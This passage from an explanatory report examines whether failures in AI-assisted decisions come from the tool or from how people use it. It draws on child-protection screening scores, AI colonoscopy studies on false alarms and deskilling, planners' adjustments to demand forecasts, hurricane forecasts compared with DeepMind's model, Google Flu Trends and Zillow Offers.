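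*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compares the scores staff saw with recalculated scores, using 11,802 reports from before and after the tool's introduction. Staff investigated 66% of all cases that carried the mandatory label, but 57% of those that carried it by mistake. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose true score was higher and about 30% of the others. The extra investigations seem to have been justified, since more than half of the investigated cases with underestimated scores led to services for the family, compared with 15% of the others in that range.

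Staff were much less successful at catching scores that were too high. Except near the top of the scale, they investigated these cases about as often as other cases with the same displayed score. They may have followed the inflated scores, or the errors may have been too small to notice. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite a study that found the opposite pattern in Maryland courts, where judges tended to accept mistakenly low sentencing recommendations for violent offenders but discount mistakenly high ones.

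The fault did not affect families at random. A false zero lowers a count only if the true count is above zero, so the fault probably affected families with longer records more often. Staff could still read the correct records, and these families may have stood out with or without a score. Comparing cases with the same correct score reduces this problem. Among cases that should have carried the mandatory label, the investigation rate was about the same whatever score staff saw.

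That result is puzzling, because the investigation rate for such cases had risen from 58% to 71% after the county introduced the tool, and a displayed score that made no difference could not have caused the rise. The tool may have prompted staff to read the records more carefully in every case, or there may have been too few badly wrong scores to reveal an effect. The fault shows that staff often corrected the tool's mistakes, but not exactly how much they relied on it.

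It also covers only one period. The staff had learned to screen calls before the tool existed, and De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people hired later would do as well. A second fault some years later could help answer this, but if staff caught fewer errors, the county would still need to find out whether they had stopped checking or had never learned how. A newer field experiment in child protection, *Better Together* (2025), suggests that a working score helps. Among the highest-scoring children whom staff chose not to investigate, those whose scores staff had seen later suffered less harm.

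### Stricter and laxer decision-makers

Many courts and hospitals assign cases in rotation, so similar cases go to people with different habits. Stevenson and Doleac mention several studies that used random assignment to harsher or more lenient judges to estimate how prison affects reoffending. The approach also eases the selective labels problem, because lenient judges release some people strict judges would have detained.

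A hospital can compare doctors who often follow its AI adviser with doctors who seldom do. In the invented example, the tool is right for 80 of 100 patients, and doctors on their own are right for 70. When the tool and the doctor disagree, an eager follower adopts 90% of the tool's right answers and 70% of its wrong ones, while a skeptic adopts 30% and 10%. With the tool, the eager follower gets about 81 right and the skeptic 75. If a broken data feed then lowers the tool to 60 right answers, as in the earlier example, with 6 disagreements where it is right and 16 where it is wrong, the eager follower drops to 64 and the skeptic to 70. A decline concentrated among eager followers therefore suggests that the tool is the cause.

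A larger decline among eager followers of the tool than among skeptics doesn't prove that the tool is at fault, because the eager followers may have become careless while the skeptics stayed the same. The two groups may also differ in other ways, such as experience or diligence. A replay test or a silent run could settle whether the tool had changed.

Identifying the eager followers is also difficult. Virginia's judges varied in how much they followed the score, and one dismissed it by telling researchers, "I also don't go to psychics." Stevenson and Doleac measured each judge's response by the jump in incarceration at the cutoff. Among the half of judges with the largest jumps, the score's introduction raised the incarceration rate of black defendants by about 4 percentage points relative to white defendants, an increase that did not appear statewide. But a judge with few cases near the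 cutoff can have a large jump by chance. If a hospital picks its most responsive doctors this way in one year, their average jump will probably be smaller the next year even if their behavior hasn't changed. The hospital should therefore use one set of cases to choose the doctors and another to measure their response.

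## What has AI-assisted colonoscopy shown about tool, use and skill?

In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a flexible camera through the large bowel and slowly withdraws it while looking for polyps (growths on the bowel wall). Some polyps are adenomas, which can turn into cancer, so the doctor removes them. Software can now analyze the video live and draw a box around anything that looks like a polyp. The doctor then decides whether the box marks a real polyp and whether to remove the growth. Researchers have studied the quality of this software, how doctors use it and what happens to their skill, often at the same hospitals.

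Most studies measure the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop or die of bowel cancer later. But the rate depends on the patients as well as the doctor, and it doesn't show how many adenomas the doctor missed. It also counts a patient with five adenomas the same as one with a single adenoma. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* notes that no randomized trial has yet shown that the AI software reduces cancer cases or deaths.

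### Gains in trials, mixed results in practice

*Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) cites a pooled analysis of 44 randomized trials with over 36,000 patients, in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7% of examinations with AI and 36.7% without it. Results in routine practice have varied more. At Stanford, where Zhou works, a three-month trial in everyday conditions found detection rates of 40.1% with AI and 41.8% without it, and the unit stopped using it. *Exploring the influence of endoscopist characteristics and artificial intelligence on adenoma detection* covers about 17,600 procedures and reports rates of 29.5% with AI and 27.3% without it. Most of the extra adenomas were very small.

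Randomized trials don't always show a gain either. In one trial of 1,373 participants in *Late‐breaking trials in IBD*, the rates were 54.7% with the software and 53.9% without it. heise online's *Colonoscopy study* reports that experienced doctors gained no measurable benefit in a German trial in private practices. The software may therefore be better in some places than in others, doctors may use it differently, or some doctors may have less to gain.

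### Equal sensitivity, different false alarms

*A prospective comparison of two computer aided detection systems* (Chung, Lee and colleagues, 2024) studied the same group of doctors in Seoul using two systems. Both systems found every polyp in a benchmark test, but system A drew false boxes on 3.2% of video frames and system B on 0.6%. Doctors spent an average of 7.6 minutes inspecting the bowel with either system. At the benchmark rates, they would see false boxes for about 15 seconds per inspection with system A and 3 seconds with system B.

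| | No AI | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 1,591 | 763 | 693 |
| Adenoma detection rate | 44.3% | 43.4% | 50.4% |
| Rate among high-detecting doctors | 48.7% | 44.5% | 52.2% |
| Rate among low-detecting doctors | 38.2% | 41.0% | 46.2% |
| Needless removals, among patients who had tissue removed | 23.8% | 29.2% | 21.3% |

After adjustment for inspection time and patients' age and sex, detection was higher with system B than with system A or no AI. System A made no clear difference to detection but led to more needless removals. Chung and colleagues suggest that system A had a "crying wolf" effect, in which repeated false alarms made doctors pay less attention to correct ones.

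The study did not record whether doctors dismissed correct boxes, so this explanation is plausible but unproven. System B may also have been better at finding difficult polyps. A benchmark on which both systems score 100% can't show which would do better on harder cases, and system B had a clear advantage for flat adenomas, which are easy to miss. However, if system A's only fault were missing polyps, high-detecting doctors should have performed at their usual level with it. They did somewhat worse with system A than without AI, which fits distraction better, although that difference could be due to chance.

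If the false alarms caused the loss, the tool needs repair, because the same doctors found more adenomas with the system with fewer false alarms. But the loss would occur in the doctors' response. If a hospital's software started producing false alarms at system A's rate while still marking every adenoma it had marked before, doctors would overlook more of the correct boxes, and the four-cell split would count this as worse use. A hospital that tested only the software's sensitivity would find nothing wrong and might send its doctors for training, so it should also count false alarms per examination. Chung and colleagues suggest that fewer than ten per colonoscopy might make doctors more willing to use such software, while earlier studies they cite found about 27.

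### A benefit that disappears during the day

Huang, Michal and colleagues (2026), in *Computer-aided colonoscopy alert fatigue and its effect on adenoma detection*, sorted 1,700 examinations at a Montreal hospital by their place in the doctor's daily schedule.

| | First three procedures | Later procedures | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| With AI | 49.9% | 39.9% | −10.0 points |
| Without AI | 39.4% | 40.9% | +1.5 points |
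| Benefit | 10.5 points | −1.0 points | −11.5 points |

Drift can't explain this pattern, because software that became less accurate over the months of the study would have lowered detection in early and late examinations alike. Harder patients or tired doctors later in the day would probably have lowered detection without AI too, but the detection rate without AI stayed about level. Most likely, doctors used the software differently as the day went on.

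The evidence is weaker than the two AI figures suggest, because the important comparison is between the two changes, which differ by 11.5 points. The published confidence intervals imply a margin of error of about 12 points around that difference, so chance could still explain it.

Huang and colleagues attribute the fall to alert fatigue, but they report no data on how doctors responded to individual boxes. Doctors may have started to ignore the boxes, as alert fatigue implies, or they may have come to depend on them and searched less thoroughly themselves. The software can mark only what the camera shows, so a doctor who waits for boxes and skips the folds of the bowel will also miss adenomas. Fewer false alarms would help if doctors were ignoring the boxes, but might make dependence on them worse. To tell which happened, researchers would need to record when each box appeared, where the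 doctor was looking and how much of the bowel wall the camera covered.

### How often doctors use the software

Doctors can also switch the software off. Barkun, Von Renteln and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Meets Expertise*, interviewed 13 Canadian doctors who had used it. Early-career doctors often responded to every box. Mid-career doctors mostly relied on their own search, treated the software as a safety net and learned to ignore false alarms. Most late-career doctors found the boxes distracting and stopped using the software, though several tried it again every few months to see whether it had improved.

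Barkun and colleagues argue that trials keep doctors' use of the software fairly steady, while routine practice lets it vary, and that this could explain the difference in results. Thirteen interviews show that the same false alarms can lead one doctor to ignore a few boxes and another to turn the software off, but they can't show how common each habit is.

*Availability and use of computer-aided detection during colonoscopy* (Rao, Wanigaratne and colleagues, 2026) looked for a link between use of the software and detection. It compared the six months before and after a Melbourne hospital introduced the software. Nurses recalled how often each of seven doctors had used it.

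| Use of the software | Doctors | Examinations: before, after | Detection rate: before, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 2 | 226, 267 | 64.2%, 58.1% |
| In 50–99% of examinations | 4 | 393, 105 | 29.0%, 41.9% |
| Never | 1 | 17, 14 | 23.6%, 14.3% |

Only the increase among the four frequent users was statistically significant. The doctors who always used the software already had a very high detection rate, so these results don't show that using it less often works better. Those doctors also went from finding 0.90 adenomas per patient to 2.08, an increase the detection rate could not reflect because it counts each patient only once.

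Even the frequent users' gain may have come partly from a change in patients. When Rao and colleagues excluded examinations done to investigate symptoms or other problems, these doctors' rate rose only from 47.0% to 50.0%. The published figures imply that it rose from about 20% to 36% in the excluded examinations, and there is no obvious reason the software would help so much more with those patients. The four doctors also did far fewer examinations in the second period, and patients across the study were older, so the hospital may have sent them different cases. The whole group still showed a gain after adjustment for age and the reason for the examination, but this adjustment can't account for differences nobody recorded.

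### The Veterans Affairs study

A much larger study avoided most of these problems by randomizing whole facilities. *Impact of Availability of Computer-Aided Detection Devices on Adenoma Detection During Colonoscopy* (Dominitz, Gawron and McKee, 2026) covers over 334,000 examinations at 42 Veterans Affairs facilities that received the software and 97 that didn't. The detection rate rose from 50.7% to 54.9% at facilities with the software and fell from 51.8% to 51.1% at the others, so the two changes differed by 4.9 percentage points.

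This was the effect of making the software available, whether or not doctors used it. According to GI & Hepatology News' *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds*, about three quarters of the 124 doctors surveyed said they used it in more than 80% of screening and follow-up examinations, but the researchers had no record of which procedures it was used in. If doctors used it in 80% of all examinations, and its availability changed nothing in the other 20%, the gain where they used it would be about 6 points, fairly close to the 8 points in the pooled trials.

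Half of the surveyed doctors thought the software produced too many false alarms, yet detection still improved. Complaints about false alarms therefore don't prove that the alarms have cancelled out the software's benefit. Doctors' impressions of that benefit were also unreliable. *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026) reports that 40% of respondents thought the software had made no difference to their detection rate.

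Detection also improved at every starting level in the study, which suggests that good doctors can benefit from the software too. But the study measured only assisted performance at the facilities with the software, so it can't show whether their doctors would now do worse without it.

### A fall in unassisted detection in Poland

The main evidence of lost skill comes from four Polish centers that began using the software in late 2021. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers 19 doctors, each of whom had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Once the centers had the software, they switched it on some days and off on others. The study compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the software was introduced with those done without it in the three months after. It left out the first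 100 examinations at each center after the introduction, when doctors were still getting used to the software.

After the software arrived, the detection rate without AI fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648, a drop with a confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 points. The rate with AI was 25.3%. If the centers had looked only at the period after the software arrived, they would have seen a benefit of 2.9 points, even though the assisted rate was 3.1 points below the doctors' earlier rate without AI. These last two differences are not statistically significant, but they show how a loss of skill could make a tool look useful.

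Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors in earlier trials who used AI for some patients may also have become worse at examining the comparison group. Zhou replies that testing this would require checking whether the doctors in each trial had examined those patients after using AI. The Veterans Affairs study is a better test because its comparison facilities did not have the software. The software can't have produced the gain there by weakening the comparison doctors' skills, so a loss of skill doesn't explain the whole benefit.

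The Polish result may not reflect a loss of skill. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, the AI researcher Venet Osmani notes that the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382, including those with AI. Busier doctors may have had less time for each patient. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge this, and explain that Poland suspended its national screening program on January 1, 2022, so the centers could take more patients from the waiting list.

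That explanation weakens the workload objection. The study counted only diagnostic examinations, and the suspension removed screening examinations from the doctors' schedules, so their total workload may have risen much less than the number of examinations the study counted. But the suspension strengthens the objection that the patients had changed, because people from the waiting list may have been less likely to have adenomas than those the centers had previously accepted.

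The later group of patients included more men and more sedated patients, which Budzyń and colleagues say should have raised detection, but it was also slightly younger, which should have lowered it. Adjusting for age and sex left the result almost unchanged. But the researchers didn't know why 35% of the earlier patients and 40% of the later ones had come for an examination. They also had no data on how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, so they couldn't check whether doctors were rushing.

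The fall also varied greatly between centers. It was 12.1 and 8.4 points at the two centers with the highest starting rates, but only about 4 points and 1 point (calculated from the published counts) at the other two. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the weaker centers had less room to get worse, or that unusually high early rates at the stronger centers had returned to normal. The second explanation could account for the differences between centers, but it explains the average fall less well because the study did not select centers for having high rates.

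Osmani also doubts that doctors with an average of 27 years' experience could lose skill in three months, and suggests that they may have changed their habits instead. Budzyń and colleagues chose a short period because experienced doctors' skills were unlikely to change for other reasons in that time. But if their skills are that stable, a change in attention explains the decline more naturally than forgetting what an adenoma looks like. A doctor used to seeing the tool's boxes may search less actively without them.

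This explanation has some support from a study by Troya and colleagues, cited by both Budzyń and colleagues and Zhou, which found that doctors' eyes traveled less across the screen when the software was on. The study doesn't show that the habit continues once the software is off. In a letter published under the same title as the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that doctors may be moving their attention to other tasks, such as exposing more of the bowel wall. They consider this safe only if hospitals preserve the skills doctors need when the software fails.

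Replying to this and other letters, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori called their work "hypothesis-generating" and said trials must determine whether the effect is real. Journalists have been less cautious. Lenharo (2026), in *Is AI ruining our skills?*, wrote that evidence suggests such skill loss is starting to happen in medicine and other fields.

### Two studies that found no loss

Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, followed doctors at one center for three years. Half of the examination rooms had the detection software. They matched 2,356 patients examined with it to 2,356 similar patients examined without it, and tracked detection with a cumulative sum, a running total that shows whether results are improving or worsening. Doctors who had found adenomas in at least 25% of examinations before the software arrived improved even when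 they worked without it. The other doctors showed no significant change without it.

The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* calls this the first robust evidence that long-term use doesn't erode skill, but notes that the software's developers were among the researchers. Doctors can also improve over three years for many reasons, and the study had no comparison group who never used the software. It therefore couldn't detect whether AI had slowed their improvement, for example if they gained 2 points but would have gained 5 without it. The editorial also says that the Polish fall occurred especially among less experienced doctors, although all 19 doctors in that study were highly experienced.

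In a Norwegian trial, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI software, while they used it, and after it was taken away. They measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm, and reported the results in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*.

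| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The inexperienced doctors seem to have kept part of their gain, but the remaining gain disappeared when the analysis adjusted for which doctors had done the examinations. Three of the seven, whose rates had been below the group's average from the start, did only 14 to 25 examinations each in the final period, which raised the group's rate. The experienced doctors' rate barely changed. The confidence interval for their odds ratio, 0.76 to 1.12, excludes a loss as large as the Polish estimate of 0.69 but is consistent with a fall from 28% to about 23%.

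The two results don't necessarily conflict. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped, so any loss may be temporary. The experienced Norwegian doctors also gained nothing from the software while they had it. If they largely ignored it, they had little chance to become dependent on it. The studies also measured different outcomes. The Norwegian study left out the smallest polyps, which a less attentive doctor may miss first. In Poland, the number of advanced adenomas per examination did not fall.

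Training with AI may even help beginners. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that doctors who had trained with it scored better on quality measures in later examinations. But the study included only six doctors, so a few talented trainees could have produced that result.

### The study that would decide it

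Budzyń and colleagues call for randomized crossover trials, in which doctors work with and without AI in random order. If lost skill takes months to return, though, the loss would carry over from the period with AI into the period without it. Randomly assigning doctors or centers to use the software for a year or not at all would avoid this problem.

The centers with AI would switch it off on randomly chosen days throughout the year. Researchers would compare detection on those days with that at the centers that never had AI. A busy winter or a suspended screening program would affect both groups. Centers would assign patients to doctors by rota and record the reason for each examination and the inspection time. Doctors in both groups could look for polyps in the same recorded videos, which would test whether they still recognize polyps but not whether they search the bowel thoroughly.

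At the end, the centers would switch off the software for several weeks to find out whether the doctors had lost a skill or only a habit, since a habit should return within days.

Detecting a fall as large as the Polish one would take about 820 unassisted examinations per group if the results were independent. If each doctor did 50 examinations and the correlation between the same doctor's results were 0.02, it would take about 1,600 examinations, or 33 doctors, per group. With the same assumptions, detecting a fall half as large would take roughly 140 doctors per group.

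The Veterans Affairs study had 269 doctors with the software and 547 without it, so it was large enough for either test. Switching the software off on random days would have provided the missing measurement. Veterans Affairs has since decided to buy the devices for all its facilities, which removes the comparison group. Calafiore mentions a large cluster-randomized trial under way in Europe testing whether the software reduces cancer cases and deaths. That trial could also test for lost skill if its AI centers added days without the software and its comparison centers have never used it.

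## What do forecasting records show about model error and human adjustment?

Colonoscopy researchers rarely knew which boxes a doctor had noticed or what she would have found without them. Forecasters keep better records, since a company can store the model's forecast, the planner's final forecast and the actual sales for each product and month, and a weather service can do the same for each storm. The outcome becomes known whatever the forecaster decided, and the forecast often doesn't affect it, as with the path of a hurricane. Sales forecasts sometimes do affect the outcome, a form of performativity, because a shop that orders too little after a low forecast can't sell more than it has.

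### Forecast value added

Forecast value added is the model's error minus the final forecast's error, usually averaged over many forecasts. It is positive if planners improved on the model. It compares planners who have the model with the model alone, so it can't show whether they have forgotten how to forecast without one. A tool's benefit is a different measure, which compares the same people with and without the tool.

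The final forecast's error equals the model's error minus the value added by human adjustment. A rise in the final error therefore equals the increase in the model's error plus the decrease in value added. There is no remainder, unlike in the loss-splitting formula for yes-or-no decisions. Suppose a company's final forecasts miss by 16 units per product in the first year and 26 in the second. The table shows three ways this could happen.

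| | Model error | Final error | Value added |
|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 20 | 16 | 4 |
| Second year, if only the model is worse | 30 | 26 | 4 |
| Second year, if only the adjustments are worse | 20 | 26 | −6 |
| Second year, if both are worse | 28 | 26 | 2 |

In the last row, the model accounts for 8 of the 10 extra units and the adjustments for 2.

A model's error can rise because demand has become harder to predict, even if the model hasn't declined. Comparing the model with a naive forecast, which repeats the previous month's sales, helps to check this. If the naive forecast's error rose from 25 one year to 35 the next, while the model's rose from 20 to 28, the model's error was 80% of the naive one in both years. Demand was harder to predict in the second year, and a new model might not have done any better.

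Value added also depends on how much error there is to remove. Planners who always remove a fifth of the model's error would remove 4 units when that error is 20 units and 5.6 when it is 28, so they would seem to have improved when they hadn't. A company should therefore track the share of the error that planners remove as well as the number of units.

### Adjustments at four companies

*Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009), the best-known study of such records, analyzed more than 60,000 forecasts and outcomes from four companies. Planners' adjustments to the model's forecasts improved accuracy on average in three of the companies. Large adjustments tended to help most, while small ones often reduced accuracy. Planners who lowered the model's forecast were much more likely to improve it than those who raised it.

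*Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2006), an earlier version, gives more detail. Three of the four companies made drugs, food and household products. They forecast monthly and adjusted between 61% and 92% of the model's forecasts. The fourth was a retailer that forecast weekly and adjusted 14% of forecasts in one product group and 8% in another. The models were simple statistical projections of past sales, and staff from sales, marketing and production met to agree on changes. The errors below are percentages of actual sales, and the means leave out the most extreme 2% of values.

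| Adjustment | Cases | Median error: model, final | Mean error: model, final |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers, upward | 4,013 | 20.2%, 17.6% | 29.1%, 39.6% |
| Manufacturers, downward | 3,392 | 20.7%, 15.7% | 46.9%, 26.6% |
| Retailer, upward | 3,049 | 21.2%, 43.2% | 32.1%, 64.9% |
| Retailer, downward | 2,409 | 25.0%, 20.9% | 40.9%, 28.5% |

Downward adjustments improved accuracy by either measure. At the manufacturers, upward adjustments improved it by 2.6 percentage points by the median but worsened it by 10.5 by the mean, which suggests that some very large mistakes outweighed many modest improvements. The use of percentage errors also contributes to this, because they count excessive optimism more heavily than excessive caution. A forecast that is too low can't miss by more than 100% of actual sales, but one that is too high can miss by any amount.

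That can't excuse the retailer's planners, since half of their upward adjustments went in the wrong direction. Among the smaller half of these adjustments, only 36% went in the right direction, which is worse than chance. Fildes and colleagues considered whether planners had merely expected a real increase too early. If so, adjustments made just after a wrong one should seldom have been wrong. But at the manufacturers, 33% of such adjustments were wrong, about the same as the overall rate of 32%.

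The retailer's records also show how a weak model can make people look useful. When planners lowered a forecast, they cut the median error from 25.0% to 20.9%, but a naive forecast would have had a median error of only 14.7%. Fildes and colleagues suggest that planners may have been reacting to flaws in the model rather than to news about the market. With a better model, the planners would have had fewer flaws to correct, so they could have added less value even if their judgment was just as good.

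### Overriding newer forecasting systems

People don't seem to have become much better at choosing when to override a forecast. In *Forecast value added in demand planning*, Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets (2024) pooled publicly available data and again found that downward adjustments typically helped, especially large ones. They found only weak evidence that planners made good use of information the algorithm lacked. Planners seemed instead to respond to irrelevant or uninformative cues. In a talk abstract, Fildes and Goodwin mention a large error in the previous forecast as one possible prompt for an adjustment.

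*Trust the machine! Enhancing the cooperation of humans and AI*, from the German logistics university KLU, describes the university's research on 30 million forecasts that a self-learning system made for a European grocery chain. Planners' changes did not improve accuracy on average, and optimism was again a reason.

Automatically correcting the planners' bias improved the forecasts in the pooled data. For example, if a company's records show that planners raise forecasts by twice as much as sales justify, software can halve their upward adjustments. This fixes a problem with the use of the tool without retraining the model or the planners, although planners who discover the correction might start to exaggerate their adjustments.

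A more accurate forecast isn't always more profitable. *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs* reports a field experiment at a spare-parts chain. The experiment compared letting merchants override the forecasts fed into an inventory algorithm with full automation. The overrides raised profitability by 4.92% on average. This is stronger evidence about cause than records of past adjustments provide.

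The profit result may be compatible with the grocery result. Running out of a part a customer needs today may cost far more than storing an extra one for a month. Merchants who know this could raise profits by forecasting too high, even if that made their forecast value added negative. The merchants may also have known more about their products than the grocery planners did. Before a company blames planners for negative value added, it should check whether the errors they introduced were expensive.

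### Hurricane forecasters and Google DeepMind

The US National Hurricane Center forecasts each storm's position and strength every six hours, for up to five days ahead. Its forecasters compare and blend many models. Since 2025, these have included AI models, one of them from Google DeepMind. The Center publishes its forecast errors after each season. *Forecast Verification Report 2025 Hurricane Season* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) compared official forecasts with the models over identical sets of forecasts, using versions of each model's output that were available in time for forecasters to use.

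The table shows the distance between the predicted and true positions, in nautical miles. The last column is a "corrected consensus", an automatic blend that weights models by past performance and is meant to correct their biases.

| | Official | DeepMind | Corrected consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantic, 2 days ahead | 49.2 | 41.4 | 52.5 |
| Atlantic, 5 days ahead | 168.5 | 173.1 | 162.4 |
| Eastern Pacific, 2 days ahead | 41.1 | 38.7 | 43.2 |
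| Eastern Pacific, 5 days ahead | 111.9 | 87.3 | 121.3 |

The forecasters' value added five days ahead in the eastern Pacific was −24.6 miles against DeepMind's model and +9.4 miles against the consensus. The consensus is arguably the fairer comparison for 2025, because Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026) describes such blends as the guidance forecasters rely on most. Nobody knew when the season began that DeepMind's new model would do best, and comparing forecasters with the best of a dozen models, chosen after the season, makes them look worse than they were.

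The size of the gap also depends on the measure. In Atlantic forecasts made two days ahead, DeepMind's error was 16% lower than that of the official forecasts. But the Center usually reports skill, the percentage by which a forecast's error is smaller than that of a simple baseline built from past storms and the current storm's motion. The official forecasts had 74% skill and DeepMind's had 78%, which helps explain why the Center calls the difference slight.

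### Falling behind while improving

The forecasters fell furthest behind DeepMind's model in the eastern Pacific, where they had one of their best seasons ever. Their five-day error there averaged 135.2 miles from 2020 to 2024 and 100.2 miles in 2025. The table shows 111.9 because it leaves out the first five storms, when DeepMind's model wasn't yet available. The storms were hardly easier to predict five days ahead, since the baseline's error fell by only 1%. In a comparison of Atlantic forecasts from 2023 to 2025 that did not include DeepMind's model, the best individual model was about 5% less skillful than the official forecasts.

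The forecasters were improving, but the best single model had improved faster, so their value added over it turned negative. Someone who tracked only that figure might have concluded that the forecasters were getting worse. The negative figure does show that they could have done better still by giving that model more weight. Cangialosi and colleagues acknowledge that DeepMind's model beat the official track forecasts up to three days ahead in the Atlantic and from two to five days ahead in the eastern Pacific. But in *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett*, an undated National Weather Service interview about the 2025 season, Hogsett said the official forecast surpassed any individual model. His claim fits the three-year comparison, but not most of the 2025 figures for storm tracks.

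Forecasts of Atlantic storm strength show how someone could make the opposite mistake and read larger errors as a decline in skill. Two days ahead, the official forecasts missed the wind speed by 13.7 knots in 2025, compared with an average of 10.0 over the previous five years. The baseline's error also rose, from 16.5 to 23.1 knots, because an unusually large share of the forecasts involved storms that strengthened rapidly. Relative to that baseline, the forecasters' skill rose slightly, from 39% to 41%.

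### The wider gap in 2026

DeepMind's lead on storm tracks seems to have grown in 2026. *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (Lowry, 2026) reports data through September 6 for the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific, supplied by James Franklin, a former branch chief at the Center. DeepMind's track errors five days ahead were up to 30% lower than those of the official forecasts. The two were about equally accurate on storm strength, where the corrected consensus did best.

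Part of the wider gap may come from where the storms were. In the 2025 table, DeepMind's five-day forecasts led by 22% in the eastern Pacific but trailed slightly in the Atlantic, so its lead across the two basins was only 6%. According to NOAA's *Hurricane season wrap-up* (2026), the Atlantic had only one hurricane in 2026, while the Pacific had a record number of storms. A shift toward Pacific storms could therefore have widened the overall gap a good deal even if neither the model nor the forecasters had changed.

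It couldn't explain a lead of 30% unless DeepMind's advantage in the Pacific had also grown. The rest of the lead could come from a better model, from forecasters using it less, or from chance, since a season has few independent storms. A percentage gap can't show whether the model got better or the official forecasts got worse. Telling these apart requires the errors of both the model and the official forecasts in both years, and the baseline's error for the same storms.

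The forecasters' starting point has also changed. In eNCA's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026), Dan Brown of the Hurricane Center says the center added DeepMind's model to some of its consensus blends in 2026. If this makes the blends more accurate, forecasters will improve on them less, even if their judgment hasn't changed.

Forecasters also have a reason not to follow the most accurate model every time. Emergency managers can't order an evacuation, cancel it six hours later and then order it again, so the Center changes its forecasts gradually, and Lowry says it knowingly gives up some accuracy by doing this. For Hurricane Lowell, which passed close to Hawaii in September 2026, DeepMind's model had the lowest average track error, but its predictions changed more from one forecast to the next than the official ones did. Franklin thought the official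 forecast had settled on the right track sooner.

Someone could use the stored forecasts to measure how much this steadiness reduces accuracy, by averaging each new DeepMind forecast with the previous one for the same time and comparing the result with the official forecast. If the averaged forecast were as steady as the official one and still more accurate, steadiness wouldn't explain the accuracy gap, and the forecasters would have good reason to rely more on the model.

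Forecasters shouldn't rely on DeepMind's model equally for everything, though. It predicted early that Hurricane Isaias would hit the western Florida Panhandle in October 2026, when conventional models pointed toward Louisiana. But Meszaros (2026) reports in *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* that it did worse than the Center's blended forecast on the storm's strength. The Center's records can show such differences, but a single measure of how much forecasters rely on the model would hide them.

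### Google Flu Trends

The cause of a failure can remain in dispute even when the error clearly came from the model. From 2008, Google Flu Trends used the public's searches to estimate what share of visits to American doctors were for flu-like illness. It produced estimates faster than the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the government agency that collects reports from doctors. Nobody adjusted the estimates before Google published them, so human adjustment could not have caused the errors.

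*The Parable of Google Flu* (Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues, 2014) found that Google Flu Trends overestimated flu prevalence in 100 of 108 weeks from August 2011. During the 2012–13 season, its estimate reached more than double the CDC's. Lazer and colleagues suspected changes to Google's search engine. In 2011 Google began to suggest related search terms, and in 2012 it began to show possible diagnoses to people who searched for symptoms such as a cough. Either change could have led people with ordinary colds to search for flu.

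Google's engineers instead emphasized heavy news coverage of the 2012–13 flu season, which they argued had led healthy people to search for flu. Lazer and colleagues replied that a panic in one season couldn't explain errors that had started more than a year earlier. This is a good argument that news coverage wasn't the whole explanation, but it could still have increased the errors in 2012–13, when they were worst.

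In a letter responding to the paper, Broniatowski, Paul and Dredze (2014) defended the use of social media for tracking flu. Their system distinguished tweets by people who said they were ill from tweets that only discussed flu, and it had performed well in 2012–13. That supports the idea that public attention to flu can mislead a model like Google's, but it doesn't show how much of Google's error came from that attention.

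Under both explanations, the same searches came to indicate less illness, so a test for concept drift couldn't distinguish them. Timing could help because a new search feature starts on a known date and stays, while news coverage rises and falls. Google could also have hidden the new suggestions from randomly chosen users and counted their flu searches. Outsiders could do neither properly, because Google had not published the search terms the model used.

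Google's flu model contained useful information despite its flaws. Lazer and colleagues compared it with a simple projection from the CDC's slightly older figures. The average error was 0.49 for Google's model, 0.31 for the projection and 0.23 for a combination of the two. A forecaster could have removed about half the model's error by correcting its estimates with the CDC's data. Google stopped publishing the estimates in 2015.

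### Zillow Offers

The property company Zillow closed its home-buying business, Zillow Offers, in November 2021. The business had used a model to predict house prices, then bought houses, repaired them and put them back on the market. Zillow wrote down the value of its houses by about $304 million in one quarter and announced it would cut about 25% of its staff. Its chief executive, Rich Barton, blamed the difficulty of forecasting house prices, so many people remember the episode as the failure of an algorithm.

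But people also influenced the offers. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that managers who wanted to buy more houses had raised offers above the model's suggestions and limited how far staff could question its prices. Shareholders who sued the company also alleged that it had added to the model's prices. If these accounts are right, the loss could have come from the model, from the additions, or from the limits on staff who might have caught errors in either.

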